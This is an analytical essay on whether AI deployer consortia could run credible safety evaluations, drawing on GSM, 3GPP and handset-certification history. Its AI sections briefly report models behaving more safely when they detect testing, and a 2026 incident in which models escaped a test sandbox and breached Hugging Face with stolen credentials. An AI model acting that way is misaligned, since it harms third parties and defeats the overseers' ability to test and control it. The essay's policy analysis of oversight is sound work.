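# Can telecom-style industry consortia produce credible AI safety evaluation regimes?

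## The question and the terms it needs

Industry consortia are groups of companies that set rules, tests or certificates for their own industry. Mobile telephony has relied on them for decades. Committees of operators, the companies that run mobile networks, and makers of handsets and network equipment write the technical rules and decide which tests a product should pass before it goes on a network. This is a large part of why a phone bought in Lisbon works in Jakarta.

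Artificial intelligence has no close equivalent. Developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the safety testing of their own products. Deployers are the organisations, such as banks or airlines, that use those models in their products or operations. Their relationship to developers is roughly that of a telecom operator to a phone manufacturer. The proposal is therefore that deployers form a consortium, write safety requirements for models, pay for tests against those requirements, and refuse to buy models that fail. The question is whether anyone outside such a consortium should believe its results.

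### From requirement to consequence

Every certification regime has five parts: a requirement, a test for it, someone who runs the test, someone who judges the result, and a consequence for failing. Certifying a mobile phone's maximum transmit power, for example, involves all five.

Somebody first has to write the requirement down. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", and every later step depends on that statement. A specification is a document that states requirements precisely enough to build and test against. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, writes the specifications for phones. It sets the maximum output power for the most common class of 4G handset at 23 dBm, about a fifth of a watt, with a tolerance of two decibels either way on most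 frequency bands. According to 3GPP's *UE Maximum Output Power*, a part of the handset test specification, a phone that transmits too strongly may interfere with other channels or systems, while one that transmits too weakly has a smaller coverage area. The owner therefore bears most of the harm from a weak phone, while interference from a strong one affects other people.

A conformance test follows a fixed procedure and ends in a pass or a fail against the written specification. To test a phone's maximum transmit power, a laboratory connects the phone to equipment that imitates a base station, commands the phone to raise its power to the limit, and measures the result. Two competent laboratories should get the same number, within a known margin of error. The test has also remained relevant as the technology changed. 3GPP kept its stated purpose almost word for word in the specification for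 5G phones.

The test laboratory may be an independent firm or a department of the manufacturer, which is one reason accreditation exists. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Test laboratories are usually assessed against another standard, ISO/IEC 17025.

After a laboratory measures a phone's power at 24 dBm, someone must still assess whether the evidence is adequate, decide that the phone meets the requirement, and issue a statement saying so. ISO/IEC call these steps review, decision and attestation. Certification, loosely, is such a statement from a body other than the product's provider, while a provider's own statement is called a declaration. One body that certifies handsets is the Global Certification Forum, whose members include operators, manufacturers and test companies. Type approval is permission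 to sell a product design, which a state, or a body acting for it, gives after samples pass set tests. The same power measurement can be used for both certification and type approval. Both rely on samples and assume that the design does not change, so neither involves checking every phone that leaves the factory.

A consequence is what happens to a product that lacks approval or loses it. Where the law requires type approval, a phone without it cannot be sold. A phone without a certificate may be legal but still hard to sell if operators decline to stock it. The certifier can also withdraw a certificate later. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, so a regime's results are only advisory unless a statute or a buyer's contract gives them force.

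An audit covers more than a test of one product. An outside auditor checks a company's practices, controls and claims, which may include how the company tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the most capable AI systems. It calls for third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards.

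A body meant to check an industry is captured when it serves the interests of those it checks, or of its own strongest members. One symptom is the false pass, a favourable verdict on an unsafe product. A false pass does not prove capture, because it can also come from honest incompetence. A captured body may also do damage by failing a rival's good product.

### What AI safety evaluation covers, and who does it

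Safety evaluation means testing what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do that could cause serious harm. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping a novice make a biological weapon. In others, testers put the model in a situation where deception or evading oversight would help it finish its task, and record what it does. Testers also check whether a determined user can get past the refusals and filters that the developer has added. These tests don't cover all the risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine, such as theft of the model, which depends on the developer's security, and social effects like addiction to AI, which may appear only among real users.

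For an AI model, the first step in the chain is already difficult, because hardly anyone has written a requirement comparable to 23 dBm. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. This problem would face any sponsor, including a consortium of deployers, which would have to invent much of what it proposed to check.

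A phone transmits the same way on a laboratory bench as in a pocket, unless its maker has rigged it. AI models, however, can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and may behave more safely in the test. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, calls this evaluation awareness. How much it weakens the evidence has to be measured, but it already means that a pass on an AI test needs more interpretation than a pass on a phone's transmission power test.

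Developers run most of the tests themselves, and a few outside groups run some. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Governments also run tests. In the United States the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this, and officials strongly encourage developers to share information about upcoming models before release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

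*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats evaluation as an enforcement mechanism that ties measurements to concrete decisions such as deployment or rollback, which is a fair description of what a regime needs. At present, though, the company that wants to release the model usually judges the results and makes the decision. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

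### Developers, states and deployers

A regime needs a sponsor, who writes or commissions the requirements, finds the money and backs the consequence. There are three candidates for AI.

Developers know the models best and control all access to them. They also have the most to lose from a bad evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries. Developers may still act first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight.

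Unlike private bodies, states can compel access and forbid a sale to everyone at once. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The usual doubt is whether states can hire the experts and keep up with the pace of AI development, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision.

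Deployers look promising because they bear some of the harm when a model fails and because they decide which models to buy. If a model leaks a bank's customer records, the customers complain to the bank. A developer can live with a critical report more easily than with the loss of its largest accounts. Deployers also seem to see a common interest. In November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council, a coalition that wants more say in AI policy. Its adviser John Bailey says in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) that developers have to report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that use their models, and that those businesses are left to manage the risk.

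But "some of the harm" is a serious limitation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. As Fortune (2026) reported, they then used stolen credentials and further exploits to breach the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was not harmed as a buyer. A check of the finished product would not have helped either, because the problem arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. When a phone transmits too strongly, much of its interference affects the operator's own network and customers, so the operator has a selfish reason to prevent it, which also protects strangers. A deployer has no such network to give it the same incentive. It could still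 make its orders conditional on how a developer runs its internal tests, but that would take the consortium well beyond conformance testing and into audits.

Deployers also have mixed feelings about the consequence. Bailey's other concern, in Mills's account, is that a "kill switch" that suddenly shuts down an unsafe model could create new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems. An airline can reasonably worry about this, but depending on a model also gives it a motive to go easy on that model. Its threat to withhold a purchase is strong before it signs the contract, but weaker after it has spent two years building workflows around the product.

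The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies checks by who carries them out. A check by the provider is a first-party activity, even if the provider uses an outside consultant whom it controls. A check by purchasers, or by an organisation that represents them, is second-party. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the product, and ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties. Deployers who judged models themselves would therefore not, strictly speaking, be certifying them. The second-party label does not discredit their checks, since the same document also applies it to consumer-protection regulators. The owner of a scheme need not operate it, so a trade association of deployers could also write the rules and leave the tests and verdicts to independent bodies.

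### Four tests of credibility

Most people who rely on a certificate cannot repeat the work behind it. Whether they have good reason to believe it depends on four things, whoever the sponsor is.

Competence means that the people who write, run and judge the tests could find a fault if there were one. For phones, accreditation provides some evidence of this. AI has no equally settled system, though Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

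Access to the product may be the hardest of the four to get for AI, whereas anyone can buy a phone and test it. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, Holz observed in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Even invited evaluators have limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,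 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Independence from those judged covers two things that ISO/IEC define separately. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again can be independent without being impartial. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for disclosure of financial ties, terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Non-financial ties can also raise suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic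 movement with strong views on AI risk. Deployers would need the same scrutiny, since some may invest in a developer or resell its models.

The remaining test is whether a developer faces a penalty when its product fails. Who imposes the penalty matters, as does how much it hurts them and the developer. The people judging a product will probably rarely impose a penalty that hurts them as much as it hurts the developer.

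No sponsor does well on all four. The people with the most competence and access work for the developers, and are the least independent. A deployer consortium could impose a real consequence and would be fairly independent, but it would start with little access and not much competence of its own. Telecom operators were better placed because they ran the networks that mobile phones had to work with.

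### Why history is not enough

The history of GSM (the digital mobile system that spread from Europe in the 1990s), 3GPP and handset certification can show that rival companies are able to write common tests and maintain them for decades, but not that the consortium caused the good results. Schemes that collapsed early also leave fewer records than those that lasted. Telecom tests mostly check whether equipment works together, and failures of that kind usually lead to dropped calls and complaints, whereas an unsafe AI model may give no sign until the harm occurs. The argument therefore needs other evidence. Comparing an industry scheme with a state-supervised laboratory, both judging network equipment, keeps the type of product roughly constant while the sponsor changes. Case reports show how telecom evaluations came to give false assurance, though not how often. Legal records show what consortia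 have done to rivals and customers, but they favour conduct bad enough to reach a court or regulator. Economic theory explains when a certifier has reason to stay honest and when buyers will pay for one, if its assumptions hold. Field experiments on auditors come closest to establishing cause and effect, but they were done in other industries. Measurement studies of AI models help assess whether anyone can test a model as a laboratory tests a handset. The only direct evidence comes from the AI schemes of deployers, developers and states, which have existed for a very short time.

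## History: how GSM and 3GPP turned specifications into tests

GSM began in 1982, when the Nordic and Dutch telephone operators proposed a common European mobile system to CEPT, the conference of Europe's postal and telecommunications administrations. Over the next five years, operators from 13 countries worked out its aims, architecture and basic technology in a committee called Groupe Spécial Mobile, the source of the initials. Unlike today's mobile companies, most of these operators were state-owned national monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected their own country's equipment makers, according to *Operators cooperation in early GSM standardisation* by Dupuis (2007), who led the French delegation. The committee, now held up as a model industry consortium, was therefore closer to a club of governments when it began.

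The committee chose its radio technology partly by experiment. Over the winter of 1986–87, the French telecom research centre ran field tests of competing designs in Paris. At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, every delegation except the French and the German preferred a narrowband design that most participants had contributed to. Those two held out for a largely proprietary wideband design that the equipment maker Alcatel was promoting.

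The deadlock ended in Bonn on 19 May 1987, when ministers from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed an agreement that confirmed the narrowband choice. Without them, the engineers might not have agreed. The Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* also commits the network operators in the four countries to cooperate on a commercial service by 1991. In *All agreed*, part of Ericsson's company history, one Nordic participant remembers that the French submitted one or two trivial improvements for appearances' sake, and that the others of course accepted them. Dupuis advises standards-writers not to expect too much from politicians, but mainly means the European Commission, whose experts doubted that the group would ever agree.

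The committee had limited power to discipline its members. It told every company offering a speech codec, which compresses a voice for transmission, to license its patents royalty-free to users in CEPT countries. When British Telecom was slow to sign, the committee barred it from the expert group on codecs. According to Manninen's dissertation, *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (2002), which draws on the committee's documents, the expert group let British Telecom take part anyway. British Telecom signed in 1987.

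### The memorandum of 1987

A manufacturer gains little from building to a common specification if nobody has promised to buy the result. Stephen Temple, an official at the British Department of Trade and Industry, drafted the operators' promise. In Ericsson's account, Temple summarizes it as a commitment to build their next networks to the agreed standard and bring them on line in 1991. This gave manufacturers a market they could plan for and a date.

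The operators signed this memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Histories disagree on how many signed. Temple's *GSM MOU* (2007) counts 14 operators. Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007) counts 15 from 13 countries, and *Our history*, the timeline of GSMA, the trade association that grew out of the memorandum, also gives 15. Manninen explains the difference by noting that the British department signed alongside 14 operators.

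According to Hillebrand's chronology, the committee finished a first set of specifications for tendering in 1988, and operators signed ten contracts for network equipment that autumn. Temple credits the coordinated procurement with pushing suppliers to invest. Manninen cites an estimate that at least ten manufacturers put ECU 300 million (the ECU preceded the euro) and 5,000 man-years into preparing to bid, for a market worth about ECU 1 billion a year. They had less than three years to develop the equipment.

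It is hard to say how much of this the memorandum caused, and its drafter is not a neutral witness. Manninen finds that in practice signatories committed to little more than opening a service in 1991, offering international roaming, keeping to the agreed interfaces and supporting the standards work. Of the 16 countries on the committee, 13 signed at once, which suggests that the operators already saw the value of moving together. Governments also encouraged this through a European directive that reserved radio spectrum for GSM. France and Germany had no analogue network in the 900 MHz band, so these two large markets were almost untouched.

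The memorandum looks most like a coordination device. Cambridge Wireless, a British industry network, reports from a talk by Temple that at least three European markets had to come online at the same time. Each operator had reason to go ahead if enough others did, and operators and manufacturers could see from the signatures that enough would. A consortium of AI deployers would need a different kind of promise, in which members agree not to buy a model that fails testing. An operator that abandoned GSM would have lost roaming and cheap equipment, but a bank that quietly bought a failed model might gain an advantage over the banks that kept their promise.

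The operators kept even the GSM promise only in part. They had set July 1991 for the launch, but by the end of 1992 only six of the European Community's twelve members had opened networks. Germany had about 90% of Europe's GSM subscribers that year. Belgium and Spain, whose operators had signed in Copenhagen, opened their first networks in 1994 and 1995, respectively.

### Networks without phones

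Manufacturers gained a formal place in the work in 1988 with the founding of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. According to Ericsson's *Shift of power*, CEPT had been a body of administrations, but manufacturers could join ETSI. The GSM committee moved to ETSI in spring 1989. Dupuis says it took three years to write the 6,000 pages of specifications needed for the first working networks.

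The tests took longer still. A GSM phone needed type approval from a national authority before it could be sold, and the full set of tests for that approval was a European norm called NET 10. To run them, a laboratory needed a system simulator, which plays the part of the network and records how the phone responds, but none was available in mid-1991. The German firm Rohde & Schwarz, the only accredited European supplier, could not meet its schedule because the standard had passed ETSI's approval procedure only that May. Manufacturers also held back because approval in one country did not necessarily count in another, and they were unwilling to produce phones in volume for one national market at a time.

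The GSM networks were ready before there were any approved phones. George Schmitt, who ran the German operator Mannesmann's mobile business, joked that GSM stood for "God Send Mobiles". Radiolinja in Finland and Vodafone in Britain opened their networks in December 1991, about half a year before the first phone was approved.

Operators in the memorandum group responded by financing the development of a simulator, and later set up a company, GSM Facilities Ltd, to share the cost, according to Sinclair's *GSM Goes to Market* (2007). In April 1992 the group and the European committee responsible for NET 10 adopted a shorter interim specification. That July, the British government explained in a notice to trading partners, GATT's *Notification* (1992), that no simulator for the full specification was available and none could be ready in a suitable time. The operators also directly influenced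 the permanent rules. In June the European Commission had told the same trading partners, in another notice that GATT circulated, that a 166-page document by the memorandum group would form the basis of a common technical regulation for GSM phones.

*Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (CEPT, 1993) set out the interim procedure. A manufacturer had to apply for interim and full approval at the same time. The phone took the shorter test, which covered only speech, on an interim simulator, and did not have to be tried on a live network. The manufacturer then declared that the design met all of NET 10, demonstrated its quality controls in production, and promised in writing to retrofit or replace any phone that later failed the full tests. If the national authority was satisfied, it gave an approval that every European country with a GSM network would accept.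 The approval expired by 1 January 1994 at the latest, and the authority could withdraw it immediately if the phone showed significant errors.

In May 1992 the operators loosened the procedure again, letting manufacturers certify some of the interim tests themselves and leaving the rest to independent testers. Sinclair dates the first approval to 26 May, while an analyst in Tech Monitor, a trade publication, dates it to 1 June. The Mobile Phone Museum's *Motorola International 3200* dates the approval of the first hand-held model to 3 September. The German authorities had certified Ericsson's pocket phone by 19 November, according to a press release in the IT History Society's archive.

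This episode is probably the closest precedent in telecoms for what a deployer consortium would face. The test was late, and buyers who badly wanted the product helped decide how much of the test to drop. They did it with some care. The manufacturers carried the cost of a mistake, the approval had an end date, and the analyst in Tech Monitor expected every model to go back for full testing, with hardware or software changes where needed. The likely harm was also small and easy to notice. In Ericsson's *God send mobiles*, one veteran remembers that only two phone models worked at the German launch, and that speech began to sound like someone crumpling metal after a minute or so.

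However, buyers who are short of a product are reluctant to penalise their suppliers. Schmitt himself did not invoke the penalty clause when Ericsson began delivering Mannesmann's order of 30,000 phones three weeks late.

The permanent regime seems to have been stricter. Under a 1991 directive on terminal equipment, the European Commission could turn technical requirements drafted at ETSI into a common technical regulation, binding in every member state. ETSI (1996) published the approval tests for phones on the original GSM band as TBR 19. According to a recollection in Cambridge Wireless' *The start of Cellular*, a British firm that licensed GSM designs to about twelve phone makers in the mid-1990s found the type approval tests harder to pass than it had expected, and its customers reached the market late as a result. The European Union's *Directive 1999/5/EC* (1999) later replaced state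 type approval of phones.

### From a requirement to a verdict

By then mobile standards were no longer just European. According to a report that Apple later filed as a court exhibit, 270 delegates attended a meeting of ETSI's mobile committee in Madrid in December 1997, including delegations from American, Chinese and Japanese standards bodies. In December 1998 standards organisations from Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea founded 3GPP to write a shared specification for third-generation phones, and a Chinese body joined soon afterwards. The operators' association also planned to open up to manufacturers and accept their applications from early 1999, according to Business Standard.

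At 3GPP, separate working groups write the requirements and the tests. RAN4 sets the 4G power limit of 23 dBm, plus or minus 2 dB, in a core specification. RAN5 turns that limit into a test, specifying which phones it applies to, how to set up the equipment, what to send to the phone, what to measure and which results count as a pass. The laboratory has to repeat the measurement at the bottom, middle and top of each frequency band, and at extremes of temperature and supply voltage.

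RAN5 also has to decide how to handle measurement error. On bands below 3 GHz, it allows the test equipment an error of up to 0.7 dB in this measurement and widens the limits by the same amount. The core specification permits 21 to 25 dBm, but the test passes anything from 20.3 to 25.7 dBm, so a phone that transmits at 25.5 dBm violates the specification but should still pass. 3GPP in effect accepts some false passes near the limits so that instrument error does not fail a good phone. This is sensible for a transmitter, because a fraction of a decibel hardly matters, but it would need a separate justification for a safety limit, where a false pass may do far more harm than a false alarm.

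Engineers at each test-equipment company can program a power measurement from the written procedure. Signalling tests, which check the messages that phone and network exchange, are more complicated, and two companies could easily interpret the same text differently. A task force at ETSI therefore writes common code for them in TTCN-3, a programming language for tests. For instance, to test whether a phone releases a connection properly, the code has the simulator set up a connection, send the release message and check whether the phone has gone idle. The code then returns a pass, a fail or, if something unrelated to the test went wrong, "inconclusive".

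Test equipment can be faulty, so it needs checking before anyone relies on its results. Equipment makers run the test code against real phones and submit the logs as evidence. A surprising failure may come from the phone, the simulator, the code or an ambiguous sentence in the core specification. If the specification is ambiguous, a member can propose a formal change to it, and the test is then updated to match.

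An ordinary laboratory gets involved only at this point. It puts a test SIM in the phone and connects the phone to the simulator, which 3GPP's *Test Equipment* defines as the whole suite of instruments that interact with the phone's antenna, sound, data port and power supply. In the power test, a reading of 24 dBm passes and one of 26 dBm fails, regardless of the laboratory's opinion of the manufacturer. The equipment can also simulate difficult conditions. Rohde & Schwarz's *Measurements on 3GPP UE's according to TS34.121 with CMUgo*, a guide to testing 3G phones, covers reception on a high-speed train.

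Most of the work in this chain comes after the requirement is written and before the laboratory runs the test. A consortium of deployers that had agreed on a requirement for AI models would still have to pay for all of that work, and probably pay again whenever the models changed.

### How 3GPP decides, and who carries weight

To become a member of 3GPP, a company must first join one of the regional standards organisations, now seven, that own the partnership. Through that organisation it becomes an individual member and can attend meetings, submit proposals and vote. Chairs look for consensus, which in practice means that nobody sustains an objection. If that fails, they can call a vote, and a proposal then needs 71% of the votes cast.

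The threshold lets a bloc with 30% of the votes cast stop any proposal. When the proposal concerns an interface, the blockers usually have a reason to settle eventually, because nobody can sell without a common interface. They would not face the same pressure over a stricter safety requirement, because if that proposal fails, the old requirement stays in force and everyone can keep selling.

Every 3GPP member formally has one vote, but a large company may have several, because its subsidiaries can join separately through different regional bodies. It can also send more engineers. Influence depends heavily on written contributions, and a firm with dozens of delegates can write more of them and defend them in parallel sessions that a small firm can't attend. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) found that links with other 3GPP members in outside technical consortia helped a firm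 influence the specifications. *Just-in-time Patents and the Development of Standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) found that companies filed patents shortly before 3GPP meetings and sent the inventors to negotiate the technology into the standard. Those patents tended to have less technical merit than others. TruePosition, which sold technology for locating phones, sued 3GPP and several of its leading members over such influence.

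The pattern is older than 3GPP. The 1987 memorandum needed 30 weighted votes to take effect, and France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had 40 between them. Manninen reports that early orders for GSM networks went almost entirely to four alliances of manufacturers and to Motorola. Ericsson, which had taken part in the radio trials, held about 40% of the world market for cellular network equipment in both 1991 and 1996. These figures do not prove that the strong firms bent the rules in their own favour. Firms with the most to sell also have the best reason to send good engineers, and the specifications would be worse without them. But after 1988 the operators, who bought the equipment, never wrote the rules alone, and the companies whose products had to pass the tests have always held much of the detailed expertise.

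### What the tests were for

Rivals agreed on rules precise enough to fail one another's products because a phone that could not connect to a competitor's base station was worthless. That is why TBR 19 dealt with what ETSI called access requirements, meaning what a phone must do to connect to a public network. Even then, the state adopted only part of the industry's work. According to a later edition of the conformance specification (ETSI, 2000), the common technical regulations drew on a subset of its tests, and companies could use the rest to check conformance themselves.

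Some of the rules protected people. The power limit protects other people from interference, and 3GPP specifies and tests emergency calls. The rules were less effective for security, because GSM-era encryption proved weak and the tests checked only whether a phone applied the cipher correctly.

The most obvious hazard to a person holding a phone is the radio energy that the head absorbs. Public authorities, rather than the operators and manufacturers in 3GPP, set the limit on this energy, largely following an international commission of scientists on radiation protection. Other standards bodies wrote the methods for measuring it. In the history of GSM and 3GPP, the industry wrote many tests because its products would not have worked without them, but there are hardly any examples of companies agreeing on a limit that made their products safer for other people without benefiting the companies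 themselves.

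## History: handset certification run by operators and manufacturers

In April 2000 the European Union stopped requiring proof that a mobile phone would work with mobile networks. Operators and manufacturers replaced the type approval tests with a voluntary scheme, which was still certifying new devices in November 2026. The scheme is a long-running example of companies checking one another's products without being legally required to.

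### What the state stopped checking

*A Guide to the EU Directive on Radio Equipment* (Delaney and van de Zande, 2001) explains that under Directive 1999/5/EC, the Radio and Telecommunications Terminal Equipment (R&TTE) Directive, manufacturers no longer needed type approval before putting a phone on sale. A manufacturer could instead declare that the phone met the law, attach the CE mark and start selling. It also had to keep a technical file available for inspection by national authorities for at least ten years after making the last unit.

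Outside bodies had little part in checking phones under Europe's Directive 1999/5/EC. A manufacturer had to carry out a set of radio tests but could do so itself. If an official European standard already listed those tests, no outside body took part, according to the European Commission's *Interpretation of the Directive 1999/5/EC* (2015). Without such a standard, the manufacturer could submit its file to a government-designated body, which had four weeks to give an opinion. The manufacturer did not have to accept the opinion, though Delaney and van de Zande warn that ignoring it could weaken a defence in court.

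The legal requirements also shrank. Every phone still had to be safe for its user and for other people, avoid disturbing other equipment, and use the radio spectrum without harmful interference. But interworking, the ability of a phone and a network to work together, was now required only if the Commission saw a need for it in a particular class of equipment. The same applied to access to emergency services and protection against fraud. In effect, the legislators left interworking to the companies that would lose money without it, while keeping the protection of other people in law.

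In the preamble to the directive, they also welcomed voluntary certification by operators, manufacturers and consumer organisations to fill the gap, as long as the schemes complied with competition law. Article 7, however, barred operators from refusing on technical grounds to connect a phone that met the legal requirements. If a phone did serious damage to a network, the government could authorise the operator to disconnect it, and in an emergency the operator could act first. But an operator could not keep a phone off its network just because the phone had failed an industry test, so any private penalty had to come from which phones operators chose to buy and sell.

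### The London agreement

The operators were the first to worry. According to the Global Certification Forum's 25th-anniversary booklet, *A Foundation for the Future*, they first tried to build a common certification scheme among themselves, through the GSMA, but found it too complicated and expensive. They needed the manufacturers, who were glad to be free of regulation and put up some resistance.

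In 1997 the operators set up a Certification Task Force, and leading manufacturers soon joined it. It became the Voluntary Certification Scheme, whose meetings led to an agreement in London on 24 August 1999. The booklet lists ten operators and eight manufacturers at that meeting, while *25 years of GCF* (Nielsen, 2024) counts nine manufacturers. Operators came from as far apart as Hong Kong, South Africa and the United States, and one served Jersey. Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson attended, as did the GSMA and a manufacturers' trade group. The list includes no regulator or consumer organisation.

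The London meeting founded the Global Certification Forum (GCF) with a double-majority rule. A decision needs a majority of the participating operators and a majority of the participating manufacturers, so neither side can outvote the other by recruiting more members. Test laboratories usually take part as observers. GCF also has many associate members, both operators and manufacturers, who pay for access to the scheme but have no vote.

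The double majority gives manufacturers a veto over new tests of their own products. Colin Hamling, who represented an operator at GCF, recalls in the booklet that operators kept asking for more tests, while manufacturers wanted to test only features that the core specifications explicitly define. GCF insisted that each test match a requirement in a core specification, and it separated conformance from performance. Battery life, sound quality and antenna performance went into an optional programme in 2011. This boundary makes good engineering sense, because a laboratory can't fail a phone against a requirement that nobody has agreed, but it also benefited manufacturers whose phones had weak batteries.

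The two sides also had to agree on how quickly a new test would become compulsory. Claus Andre Madsen, then at Nokia, remembers that the manufacturers asked for six months and the operators for two weeks. They settled on 110 days at a meeting Nokia hosted in Helsinki.

Most of this history comes from GCF and its veterans, who were celebrating an anniversary. Even so, they acknowledge in the booklet that disagreements were frequent and decisions slow in the early years, as one would expect when each side can block the other. A deployer consortium that copied the double majority would gain the developers' expertise but give them a veto over every test.

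### A handset's route to a certificate

To certify a new 4G phone, a manufacturer first has to join the Global Certification Forum (GCF). Full manufacturer members must have a quality-management system that meets the ISO 9000 series of standards. The manufacturer then declares which features and frequency bands the phone supports, and an assessor matches those features to test cases. GCF's *IoT End Product Certification Guide* (2025) also describes this matching step for other connected devices. According to GCF's 2017 brochure, *GCF Certification*, the assessor is a named individual with demonstrable experience. Full members must have an assessor on staff, while associate manufacturers have to hire one from outside.

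The test cases come from a database that held more than 8,400 of them in June 2022 (Nielsen, 2022, *New DCC Database Platform Strengthens GCF for the Future*). Most come from 3GPP's test specifications, but GCF decides which ones to use for certification. A member proposes a new area to cover, the members approve it, and a working group selects the tests. A test can become a certification criterion only after someone has shown that it works on real test equipment on at least one frequency band. GCF may update the database on any day and makes major revisions every quarter.

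Several versions of the criteria may be valid at once, and the manufacturer can choose among them. CAICT, a Chinese research institute for the telecoms industry, explains that each version has an expiry date and sorts its test cases into six classes. The phone has to pass only those in classes A and B. A phone can therefore be certified without undergoing the newest tests, because they are not yet validated or the transition period is still running. This hardly matters when the risk is a dropped call, but an AI developer may release more than one model in 110 days, so a new safety test on the same timetable could arrive after the model it was meant for.

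The phone then goes to a laboratory for conformance tests on a network simulator. The laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and may run only the tests its accreditation covers. According to the Global Certification Forum (GCF)'s *Testing (RTO)*, any member that tests products, except an associate member, can apply for recognition, so a manufacturer with an accredited laboratory may test its own phones. In April 2024 GCF recognised 67 laboratories in 11 countries for conformance testing.

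After the simulator tests, engineers try the phone on live networks in field trials. Hajo Schulze, a long-serving GCF director who represents operators, calls the simulator a clean, artificial environment and the live network a dirty one. Real networks contain equipment from different suppliers in different configurations, and a phone that follows the specification perfectly can still fail on one of them. For tests of calls between two phones, CAICT says the second phone should be a certified model from another manufacturer with a different chip. GCF made field trials mandatory for 4G devices in 2010.

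The trials depend on operators offering their networks, and there were not always enough of them. Hamling remembers operators pushing for trials of new features before the equipment in most networks could handle them. Engineers had to travel to wherever a suitable network existed, and GCF sometimes exempted phones from a test until networks could support the feature. In November 2015, Jolly told an industry audience in Africa that only two of the qualified networks had declared support for voice calls over 4G (*The Future of Device Certification around the World*, 2015).

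Field trials are perhaps the part of this regime that AI deployers could copy most easily, because deployers, unlike developers, control the workplaces in which a model has to function. Operators also learned about faults in their own networks from the trials, which gave them a selfish reason to take part. But field trials find problems that turn up in ordinary use, and would be much less likely to find a model's rare or deliberately hidden behaviour.

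The assessor uses the results to check that the phone has met every applicable criterion. The manufacturer then uploads the results to a folder on GCF's website and submits a declaration. GCF's office looks for errors, lists the phone as certified and notifies the operators. An operator that disagrees can challenge the certification through a set procedure, which Jolly describes as one of six safeguards of the scheme's integrity.

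GCF certification is closer to a supplier's declaration, which the supplier's customers have agreed to take seriously, than to certification as ISO/IEC define it. The manufacturer makes the declaration, and its own employee may have chosen the tests and judged the results. GCF sets the criteria and the rules on who may test, and it brings in operators who will notice if the declaration is wrong.

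### PTCRB, the American counterpart

North American operators rely on a second scheme, PTCRB, which belongs to the certification arm of CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association. The two schemes differ mainly in who runs them. CAICT finds that they refer to largely the same standards, apart from antenna and field tests.

According to PTCRB's *Working Groups*, a steering group of network operators, co-chaired by AT&T and T-Mobile, directs the plenary, which defines the certification requirements. Manufacturers, chip makers and test laboratories sit with the operators on an industry council that manages the working groups. In late 2026, the plenary's chair worked for a laboratory, its vice-chair for T-Mobile and its secretary for Samsung. PTCRB's account of these groups does not mention a voting threshold or anything like GCF's double majority. The operators therefore have greater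 control through the steering group, but they may not be able to outvote everyone else on each test.

PTCRB's *Program Management Document* (2025) describes certification as a check that a device meets the minimum requirements for registration on the participating operators' networks. That ties the certificate to the network more directly than GCF does. GCF requires manufacturers to join before they can certify a device, but PTCRB does not.

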